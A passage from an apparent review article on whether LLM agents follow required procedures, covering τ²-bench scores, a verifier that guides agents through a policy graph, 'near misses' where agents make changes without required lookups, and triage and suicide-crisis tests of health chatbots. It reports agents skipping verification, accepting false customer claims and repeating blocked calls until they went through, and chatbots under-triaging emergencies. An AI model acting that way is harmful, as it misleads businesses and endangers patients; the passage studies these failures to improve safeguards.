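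Barres and colleagues also rewrote the telecom policy as a workflow, with more specific steps for each type of problem. This slightly raised the scores of both models, with and without a customer, but not nearly enough to make them reliable. The workflow lowered scores when the agent also received the exact list of tool calls that would solve the task. The researchers suspect that it confused agents that already had the answer.

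### Scores in 2026

The best models now score close to 100% on the telecom tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for that model, released in March 2026, and 98.7% for GPT-5.2. *Tau2 Telecom*, a results tracker from LLM Stats, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. Scores from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, are a little lower. According to AIgazine's *Grok 4.20 Hits 96.5% Accuracy*, GLM-5 led the Artificial Analysis telecom leaderboard with 98.2%, and Grok 4.20 came second, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

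Testers have largely moved on to harder benchmarks. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no τ²-bench score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's overall index that included the telecom tasks. Version 5.0.1, covered in Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests, and none of them is τ²-bench.

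The airline tasks seem to leave more room for improvement. *τ²-Bench Airline*, an undated leaderboard of unclear origin, ranks Claude Fable 5 first with 80.2%. A perfect score on these tasks may not be possible. In 13% of the airline conversations that Barres and colleagues checked by hand, the simulated customer made an error that prevented the agent from completing the task, compared with 6% in telecom. *PolicyBank* (2026) also reports that some of the benchmark's answer keys contradict its written policies.

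These near-perfect telecom scores are hard to reconcile with *PolicyGuide*, an August 2026 study by Seongjae Kang and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea. Without help, their GPT-5.4 agent completed only 38.4% of telecom runs, about 60 percentage points below OpenAI's figure for the same model. Its pass^4 was 0.193, whereas the 1.1% failure rate in OpenAI's results implies a pass^4 of at least 1 − 4 × 0.011, or about 0.96.

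The most likely explanation is a difference in reasoning effort. According to OSS Report's *GPT-5.4*, the model does no reasoning by default when developers call it from their own software. If Kang and colleagues kept that default, they tested a much weaker agent than the one that earned OpenAI's headline score. OpenAI also ran τ²-bench with reasoning switched off, for developers who need quick replies.

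The simulated customer may also have contributed. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom* lists HyperCLOVA X 32B Think at 92.3% with GPT-5.1 as the customer and 65.1% with GPT-4.1, the customer in the KAIST study. But GPT-5.1's score as the agent was nearly the same with either customer (81.2% and 80.9%). The KAIST agent also completed 87% of telecom runs with GPT-4.1 as the customer once it had help, so most of the tasks were solvable with that customer.

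### Checking single actions or guiding the whole workflow

Many safeguards check one action at a time. Before the agent makes a change, such as cancelling a booking, separate software compares the proposed tool call with the policy and blocks it if it breaks a rule, which can prevent a good deal of harm. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an LLM judge found that 9.7% of τ²-bench runs by unguarded agents contained at least one tool call that broke the policy. The rate was about 15% for the two smallest models and 5% to 8% for the three larger ones.

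Kang and colleagues work out when such a check is enough. An unfinished conversation is valid if the agent can still complete it in line with the policy. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid conversation invalid. A checker that never makes mistakes and can always block keeps the agent on the required pathway if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation.

In retail, the first deviation is usually the change itself, such as a refund. The agent can look up the order at any time before issuing the refund, so a check at that point comes early enough. In telecom support, the first deviation can be an instruction to the customer. If the agent tells the customer to reset the network settings before finding out what is wrong, a later check can't undo that. In some troubleshooting tasks, the agent makes no changes itself, so a check on changes would never run.

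By the researchers' count, 27 of the 50 telecom requirements have to come after the outcome of another required step. The same is true of only two of the 43 airline requirements and one of the 28 retail ones.

Their external controller is meant for policies of the telecom kind. GPT-5.4 first compiles each policy into a graph, with 127 nodes for telecom, 104 for retail and 158 for the airline. The researchers checked the graphs against the policies but did not edit them. During the conversation, a second copy of the model, the verifier, does the following before the agent answers each customer message:

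1. It lists the customer's open requests and finds the recorded position of each in the graph.
2. It moves each request forward for as long as the conversation meets the condition at the current node. The customer's word is enough for choices and consent, but any fact that the policy depends on needs a tool result.
3. It stops at the first unmet step and writes an instruction for the agent.

Ordinary code then stores the new positions and adds the instruction to the agent's input.

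For example, a customer asks for a seat on a particular flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent tries to book it immediately. The verifier tells the agent to ask for the customer's ID, look up the profile, and then handle the flight search, payment, baggage and insurance, giving one instruction at a time. It authorises the booking only after the customer confirms a summary.

Unlike Sword Health's Arbor, this controller leaves the agent with the whole policy and all its tools, and the agent can ignore its advice. If the agent attempts a change too early, the software blocks the call and runs the verifier again, but it blocks only once per customer message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat blocked changes immediately, all 182 repeats went through.

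### Results in the three domains

Kang and colleagues ran every task four times with a GPT-5.4 agent. They compared runs that used the verifier with runs that used PolicyGuard and runs that had no safeguard. PolicyGuard, their earlier check on single changes, also reads the whole conversation, but it acts only when the agent proposes a change.

| Domain | Measure | No safeguard | Check on single changes | Verifier with graph |
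|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | pass^1 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.775 |
| Airline (50 tasks) | pass^4 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | pass^4 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | pass^1 | 0.384 | 0.406 | 0.866 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | pass^4 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

The verifier raised mean pass^4 from 0.42 to 0.62, mostly because of telecom, where the number of tasks completed four times out of four rose from 22 to 70. In retail, that number rose from 68 to 70, which could easily be chance. In airline, the verifier clearly beat the unguided agent but led the check on single changes by only two tasks.

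This fits the researchers' account of the policies. Where order matters, guiding the whole workflow helps a lot and checking single changes does almost nothing. Where the requirements are mostly conditions on a single change, the two approaches do about equally well. Another possible reason retail scores barely changed is that the retail rules are close to common sense, so presenting them better adds little. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions in an earlier test, its retail score fell by only 4 points, while its airline score fell by 22.

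The telecom gain would probably be much smaller for an agent that reasons before it answers. If such an agent already completes 98.9% of runs, the verifier can hardly improve the outcome, although it could still improve the procedure. The airline results for other models also suggest that agents with higher initial scores gain less. With the verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.48 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check on single changes also brought Claude to 0.78.

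The verifier made conversations take more than five times as long. A telecom conversation went from about 46 seconds to about four minutes, including the time for the simulated customer's replies, and a customer on the phone would notice the extra pauses. The verifier costs between $0.34 and $0.56 per conversation, which many companies could afford.

### The same graph in the agent's own prompt

A company might hope to get the same benefit more cheaply by giving the graph to the agent itself. Kang and colleagues tested this, and also tested the verifier with the original policy text in place of the graph. They used all 50 airline tasks and the benchmark's smaller sets of 40 test tasks for retail and telecom. These are the pass^4 scores:

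| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the policy text | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with the graph | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

With the graph in its prompt, the agent reliably completed 13 telecom tasks instead of 10, a difference too small to mean much. In retail, it reliably completed 14 instead of 23. All nine lost tasks required a change to a customer's order, and the agent did no worse on requests it should have refused. A graph of 104 nodes adds a lot of text for a policy with almost no fixed sequence of steps, and it may have made simple requests look complicated.

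On telecom, the verifier reliably completed 27 tasks with the graph but only 14 with the policy text alone, when it had no recorded position to return to. FlowAgent, another controller, also completed 14. It used a version of the same graph, but kept the procedure in the agent's prompt and checked only whether the agent made tool calls in a permitted order and whether it repeated them.

The apparent retail gain of 0.15 is weak evidence because it comes from only 40 test tasks. The verifier added six reliable successes on those tasks but only two on all 114. If both figures come from the same runs, the verifier did worse than the unguided agent on the other 74 tasks, with 41 reliable successes against 45.

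Pass^4 also misses the main benefit of putting the graph in the agent's prompt, because it measures only outcomes. Two of the researchers separately wrote down the steps that each telecom task requires and the order they must come in, then reconciled their lists. They used the result as a process check on the 160 telecom test runs of each set-up:

| Set-up | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure |
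|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 |
| Check on single changes | 88 | 21 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 |
| Verifier with the policy text | 104 | 68 |
| Verifier with the graph | 142 | 90 |

Putting the graph in the prompt more than doubled the number of runs that fixed the phone by the required steps, though the agent did not fix more phones overall. This change needs no second model. The check on single changes slightly increased the number of right outcomes but slightly reduced the number of runs that both reached the right outcome and followed the procedure.

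Even with the verifier, 52 of the 142 runs with the right outcome failed the process check (false-passes, in CXBench's terms). Kang and colleagues did not establish why, but they did examine the 18 runs with the wrong outcome. In all 18, the errors involved transferring the customer to a person. In ten, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer although the policy offered a fix. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was necessary but never made it.

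### Near misses

Agents often make changes without first looking up the facts that a policy requires to justify them. *MANTRA* (2026) found this pattern by turning procedure manuals into checks on an agent's tool calls. In 76% of failed checks, the agent had never made a required call. Calls in the wrong order were much rarer.

An agent can skip a required check and still reach the right result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline to cancel a booking and says they made it this morning. The policy allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If the agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and the customer was telling the truth, the final database is still correct. A near miss is a change that the agent makes without the information needed to confirm that the policy allows it, in a run that ends with the right outcome.

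To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues use software to convert each rule about a change into code. The code for the 24-hour rule, for instance, has to fetch the booking date. They then search the log for an earlier tool call that returned the same information, and count a near miss if there is none. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the best version of the method found every near miss in those runs with no false alarms.

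Six models attempted a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks, with four runs per task. Between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something were near misses. The share would be higher among successful runs alone, because the denominator includes runs with the wrong outcome, which by definition can't be near misses. Models that broke the policy outright more often did not clearly have more near misses.

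The agents' most common departure from the required pathway was moving a customer to a new flight without checking that it was available. The researchers had added the tool for this check to the benchmark, which may make the omission look worse than it was. But a flight search would also have met the requirement, and the agents skipped that too.

Kang and colleagues count individual changes instead of whole runs, and include only successful runs of tasks that required a change. The unguided GPT-5.4 agent made 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes without a required lookup. The verifier reduced these figures to 15.6% and 34.7%. With the check on single changes, the airline figure was higher than the unguided agent's, at 32.5%, and the retail figure was almost the same, at 47.3%, even though this check runs at the moment when the missing lookup matters. The method found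 no such near misses in telecom with any set-up, but it could not represent the order of steps on the phone or evidence from the conversation, such as whether the customer was travelling.

The retail figure is higher but may be less worrying, because the shop's tools reject some ineligible changes. A skipped lookup at the airline is more likely to lead the agent to approve an ineligible customer's request.

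Test customers usually tell the truth about such facts, but some real customers will not. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a clinic offers discounts to Gold members. When a patient mentioned being a Gold member while booking an appointment, almost every agent calculated the price without checking the membership. A patient who falsely claimed membership would have got the discount from these agents. The KAIST verifier does not treat a customer's statement as proof of such facts, and it also made the agent less likely to give in to manipulative customers.

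## Emergencies and suicidal users in tests of health chatbots

A chatbot that tells a patient with a medical emergency to see a doctor tomorrow has left a required pathway only if its instructions included a rule for such cases. Otherwise, it has misjudged the urgency. The patient is in the same danger either way, but the remedy differs, because an external controller can only enforce a written rule. Most tests of health chatbots measure how well they judge urgency without giving them a pathway, so these tests are weak evidence of how often agents leave one.

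These tests usually count under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. The rate depends on which cases the researchers include, since a chatbot can't under-triage a patient who only needs rest. The rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a symptom checker that sent everyone to emergency care would have an under-triage rate of zero.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Clinicians wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. The researchers ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the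 patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as lack of insurance, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care. It had no rules for choosing between them, so its errors were misjudgements and not deviations. Three physicians set the correct level, using clinical guidelines and their own expertise. Half of the cases had a single correct answer, with these results:

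| Care the case required | Cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In the other 33 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the four emergency cases cover only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of these, ChatGPT Health identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

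The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the main artery. None of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged these cases. Adding them to the original 64 responses would lower the emergency under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies the chatbot misses, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases that have an "element of time", where the patient is stable now but may not be for long.

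All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with blood results. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. The results were only moderately abnormal, and they seem to have made it judge the case less urgent. Across all the cases with a single correct answer, however, including such findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because they stopped it from sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor.

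### Relatives' reassurance and crisis banners

In the other half of the cases, two neighbouring levels of care were acceptable. For these cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) when family or friends had played down the symptoms and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when they hadn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The raw counts give about 4.5, so the published figure presumably comes from a model that compares each case with itself.

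The effect was real but mostly not dangerous. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a reassuring comment stayed within the acceptable range. Reassurance had no significant effect in the cases with a single correct answer.

More worryingly, ChatGPT Health often failed to show its crisis banner, a "Help is available" message that links to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, with 16 responses each, and the banner appeared in only four of the cases. It appeared in one of the six cases where the patient had thought of a method and three of the eight where the patient hadn't. The researchers call this pattern inverted because naming a method usually signals greater danger, but the difference is too small to establish a pattern from 14 cases.

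A direct comparison is more convincing: the banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and a method, but in none when the same message also contained normal blood results. Blood results have no bearing on whether someone needs a helpline. The banner presumably follows an OpenAI rule, but the test can't show whether the software broke that rule or the rule itself was bad.

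### Retests on later models

According to OPB, OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT. It has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but this is a weak defence because people will describe emergencies to it anyway. The first objection is stronger because the test prompt required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions.

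Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format matters. They took the basic version of each of the 60 cases and ran it on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. They used the original prompt and three variations on it:

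| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format barely affected overall accuracy, but it tripled under-triage in the emergencies. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage still advised care within 24 to 48 hours, and usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The two LLM judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often rated this answer as not urgent enough. A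 physician who reviewed two such answers without seeing the judges' verdicts considered both appropriate and safe.

The models may also have given different advice in free text, because they generated a new answer for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from the effect of scoring. They also withdraw a simpler claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. In their first experiment, which used their own asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most a quarter of the runs when they had to pick a letter and in every run when they could write freely. With the original cases, the effect was reversed.

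In the asthma case without test results, the models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and they did no better with the other formats. The reviewing physician disagreed that this patient, who can still speak in full sentences, must go to the emergency department at once. Since asthma produced most of the original errors, the 52% figure depends heavily on a disputed label.

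The retest doesn't show that later models are safer either. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency cases (25%) in their basic versions, but four cases are too few to distinguish that rate from the later models' 17%.

Other recent tests have found lower rates than 52%. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, which generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care. Rates vary so much between specialties and formats that no single rate describes health chatbots.

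### Late-life depression

Older people in danger of suicide may give only indirect signs, such as putting their affairs in order or saying they are a burden. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions from the viewpoint of older adults and their carers to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They used the consumer versions available in July 2026. This was again a test of judgement, with no clinical guideline supplied and no follow-up allowed. Two psychiatrists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

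For crises, the psychiatrists looked for five elements. The answer should recognise how serious the situation is, recommend immediate emergency or crisis assessment, and advise that the person should not be alone. It should also advise involving a relative or other trusted carer and reducing access to medication or other means of harm.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete crisis response (30 responses each) | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
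| Under-triage, high-risk questions (30 each) | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Under-triage, all questions (90 each) | 10.0% | 15.6% | 22.2% |
| Major safety error, all questions (90 each) | 5.6% | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Incomplete responses were much more common than under-triage but less serious. Many probably told the person to get immediate help but left out something else, such as advice to remove stored medication. These figures are imprecise because each is based on 30 responses. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's 40% is about 25% to 58%.

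The chatbots never saw the five-part checklist, so leaving out a part was not a deviation. A health service could easily put the checklist into its chatbot's instructions, and the same omission would then be a skipped step. Xiao and colleagues' results give such a service a baseline to improve on, but they do not measure how well a chatbot would follow the list.

The researchers also asked 30 of the questions a second time, in new conversations. ChatGPT's advice was clinically consistent with its first answer for 90% of them, Gemini's for 83% and Doubao's for 73%.

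### Repeatable answers that are still unsafe

Developers can make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested whether this also makes it safer. The model, GPT-4o-mini, read descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and chose one of ten actions, from rest to calling an ambulance. Harada combined six urgent scenarios with invented patients to make 24 test items and ran each many times. For five of the six scenarios, only the emergency department or an ambulance counted as acceptable.

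A low temperature makes the model pick its most probable answer more often, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong. About 45% of runs gave the most common answer for their item at a temperature of 1, compared with more than 90% at a temperature of 0. Under-triage stayed between 99.7% and 100% in every setting, which works out to one adequate answer in 1,422. The usual choice for a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement was self-care.

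A failure rate this close to 100% probably has more to do with the instructions than with medical knowledge. Harada's prompts told the model to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician, so it may have acted out what an ordinary person would do instead of giving advice. In the milder cases, every action short of emergency care counted as acceptable, and the model made no errors. A model that never recommended emergency care would have produced almost the same results. The audit also covered only one small model from 2024 and gave it no escalation rule to follow. The results are good evidence that repeatability and safety are separate, but they don't reliably show how often current chatbots miss emergencies.

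Adding rules can also make a model more consistent without making it safer. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared an emergency triage tool with and without extra rules on 10,030 hospital cases. In a separate check that repeated 40 cases 20 times each, the version with rules always gave the same urgency level for the same case, while the version without them gave the most common level for each case 85% of the time. But the version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of the 10,030 cases, compared with 13.1% for the other. Among the most urgent patients, the rates were 85.1% with the rules and 67.1% without. The model may have applied the rules badly, or the rules may have led it to choose less urgent levels.

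### Triage rules when the facts arrive in sequence

An emergency nurse hears the main complaint first and learns the rest through questions and measurements. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise their assessments as this information comes in. Unlike most of the studies above, it gave the models a pathway, the Emergency Severity Index, which is a triage procedure that most US emergency departments use. The procedure appeared in the instructions under a heading that told the models to follow it exactly.

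The index has five levels. Patients who need immediate life-saving treatment are level 1. Those who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain are level 2. The rest go into levels 3 to 5 according to how many kinds of hospital resources, such as blood tests or scans, they are likely to need. A dangerous vital sign, such as a heart rate above 100 in an adult, moves a patient from level 3 to level 2.

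Six models assigned levels to patients in 425 conversations that language models wrote from hospital records and 50 that clinicians wrote. Each model gave a level after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points. The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It weights each error by the square of its size, so mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

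The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. All of them scored lower at every point in the conversations, and reading more of the conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Removing the opening exchange changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.21, depending on the model, while removing some of the later turns made almost no difference.

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. The complaint apparently outweighs the other facts wherever it appears. When the researchers moved the opening exchange, which contains the complaint, to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models had read it.

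GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they listed more in the more urgent cases. But for the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six from the first point to the last.

In another experiment, the models could wait for more information before deciding. Most decided after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, so the conversations contained the necessary information. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.280.

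These were written conversations, and the main runs had the models' reasoning switched off. Switching it on helped only one small model, and only slightly. In Sword Health's test, more reasoning greatly improved the single-prompt agent's accuracy, possibly because those models mostly had to find their place in a large decision tree, whereas the hard part here was weighing the facts.

It is unclear how many of these errors broke a stated rule. Leaving an adult with a heart rate of 120 at level 3 plainly breaks one, but the procedure leaves room for judgement about whether a patient is "high-risk". The agreement score counts both kinds of error together. Software could apply the heart-rate rule without a language model, as systems that follow a fixed flowchart do, but someone or something would still have to judge the risk.

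### Crisis protocols in the instructions

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave models a protocol, written with clinicians' help, for replying to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It distinguishes three levels of concern and explains how to acknowledge what the person has said, check their immediate safety and connect them with support. Eight models replied to about 3,200 social media posts from three collections, with and without the protocol, and with and without a label describing the post's suicidal or self-harm content.

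The judge, GPT-5-nano, checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information about help. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault when the models received neither the protocol nor the label. When they received both, 2% to 3% did. The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection.

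Telling the models only that the person was suicidal did not help. On the Reddit posts, this label significantly increased faulty replies for four of the eight models and reduced them for none. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, almost stopped refusing to engage, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Instructions on what to do were more important for these models than the label.

This is encouraging, but the judge looked for general faults and did not check each required step, so the result doesn't measure how often the models followed the protocol. The judge was a small language model, and each test consisted of one post and one reply. In a real conversation, the person might deny being in danger, change the subject or reveal a plan only after ten messages.

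Several multi-turn tests exist, but they mostly apply their standards after the conversation. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 369 therapy sessions between six AI agents and 15 invented patients with alcohol problems. When a patient was in crisis, an LLM judge checked whether the agent asked directly about the danger, tried to calm the situation, urged the patient to call emergency services, and alerted a human supervisor where possible. Agents sometimes failed to de-escalate suicide risk. The framework treats each agent as a black box, so a missing step shows poor crisis care but not necessarily that the agent disobeyed instructions.

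*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a judge model grades simulated conversations against a rubric from practising clinicians that includes when to hand the user over to a person. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations and records at each turn how much danger the user is in and whether the chatbot has recognised it. Researchers could use these records to measure how late an escalation comes, as well as whether it happens.

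No published multi-turn test appears to put a crisis protocol in a chatbot's instructions and then count how often the chatbot follows each step. Such a test would be the closest mental-health equivalent to the customer-service benchmarks. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* reports that, in live use, a public chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease failed to trigger its intended emergency protocol in one explicitly suicidal conversation.

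## What prompt wording and document retrieval change

An organisation can change the text a model receives by rewording the instructions or by changing which documents reach the model during the conversation. The crisis protocol that cut faulty replies to suicidal posts is an example of the first method, since it was only text in the instructions and needed no new software. Both methods are easier to try than an external controller, but neither forces the model to take a particular next step.

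### Three prompts for the same patients

*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested three prompt wordings on 45 real cases from a website where people describe their symptoms and ask a doctor for advice. Two physicians agreed on the right level of care for each case: emergency care for two, a doctor's appointment for 30 and only self-care for 13. Ten ChatGPT models assessed every case ten times with each prompt, which produced 13,500 answers.

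All three prompts defined the levels of care and fixed the format of the answer. They differed in what the model had to do first:

- The default prompt asked for the answer and nothing else.
- The recognition-primed prompt borrows from a theory of how people make quick decisions in familiar situations. It asked whether the case resembled a typical one and what the usual decision would be. The model then had to imagine carrying out that decision and change it if it wouldn't work.
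- The data-frame prompt borrows from a theory of how people make sense of unfamiliar situations. It asked the model to form an interpretation of the case, look for details that didn't fit, and weigh other interpretations.

| Cases | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Self-care (13) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Doctor's appointment (30) | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

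Nearly all of the improvement came from the self-care cases. With every prompt, the models erred toward recommending more urgent care than the patient needed, and this accounted for 88% of their errors. The overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that sent all 45 patients to a doctor's appointment would also score 66.7%.

A prompt that makes a model less cautious can also make it miss emergencies. GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care with the default prompt, but correctly did so in 39% of self-care runs with the data-frame prompt. With that prompt, it also gave non-emergency advice in 4 of 20 emergency runs, which it never did with the default prompt. Those 20 runs covered only two emergency cases, far too few to estimate how often this would happen. A health service would need to know the rate before using such a prompt.

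The two versions of GPT-5.2, the newest models in the test, did not improve. They scored between 52% and 58% with all three prompts and almost never recommended self-care. A company that finds a helpful wording for one model may therefore have to look for a new one when it changes models.

Kopka and Feufel suggest that prompts modelled on human judgement can work better than telling a model to reason, but they didn't test a plain instruction to reason. The default prompt asked for no analysis, while the other two required it before the answer, which may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the models that already reason before answering also improved. None of the prompts contained a required pathway, so the results provide little evidence about skipped steps.

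### Set questions before each reply

Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, came closer to measuring adherence. They work at Emcie, which develops Parlant, an open-source framework for customer-facing agents. A business using Parlant writes its instructions as rules of the form "when X, then Y". Deciding which rules apply at a given moment can be difficult. For example, a pizza shop's agent might have to offer a two-for-one deal once while a customer is ordering, but avoid recommending pineapple throughout the order.

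Attentive Reasoning Queries are set questions that the model must answer in writing before it decides. Suppose the rule is to check the stock when a client asks for a drink. The model has to do the following:

1. It copies out the condition and explains whether it holds now.
2. It copies out the action and says whether the agent has already taken it.
3. If the agent has, it says whether something new, such as a request for a different drink, calls for taking the action again.
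4. It scores the rule from 1 to 10, and the software activates rules that score 6 or more.

Copying the rule out puts it right next to the decision, where the model is less likely to overlook it.

The researchers ran 87 scenarios five times each with GPT-4o. In one version the model answered directly, in another it reasoned step by step in its own way, and in the third it answered the preset questions.

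| Scenarios | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which rules apply | 70.4% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Producing the whole reply | 85.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| All 87 | 81.5% | 86.1% | 90.2% |

The scenarios that agents passed only with the set questions mostly involved deciding whether to repeat an earlier action or avoiding offers of services that the business doesn't provide. Mistakes on either are real deviations from the required pathway, so the method addresses the right kind of failure.

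The advantage over free reasoning is small, though. Four points is three or four scenarios out of 87, and Karov and colleagues report no significance test. Their set-up also favoured the set questions, because the worked examples in that prompt included sample answers to the questions, while those for free reasoning showed only the final output. The researchers say they kept the questions general, but they also call for tests on scenarios "not used during ARQ development", which suggests they developed the method partly on these 87. The method also makes the model write more. The three model calls needed for each reply produced an average total of about 1,435 tokens with set questions, 915 with free reasoning and 170 with neither.

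*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on instructions, including simple ones such as writing at least 400 words, and found that explicit reasoning could lower compliance. Reasoning may help most when the model has to work out which instruction applies, as in Sword Health's triage tree, and may distract it when the instruction is obvious.

### Choosing among 100 medical flowcharts

Better search fixes the problem when the software fetches the wrong procedure, but not when the model receives the right one and fails to follow it.

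The self-triage system in *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* has separate test results for choosing a procedure and for moving through it. It uses 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide, made up mostly of yes-or-no questions, and divides the work among three agents:

1. The retrieval agent receives the patient's age, sex and opening complaint. A similarity search finds the ten charts whose descriptions are closest in meaning, and GPT-4o-mini picks one of them or reports that none fits.
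2. The decision agent reads the chart's current question and the patient's reply. It records whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds certain. The system moves to the next question only after a definite answer.
3. The chat agent writes the message to the patient, which either asks the next question or tries again with the current one.

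To test the first agent, the researchers had four language models each write 2,000 opening complaints, 20 for every chart. The right chart was the one that the complaint had been written for. These are the averages over the four sets:

| Method | Right chart |
|---|---|
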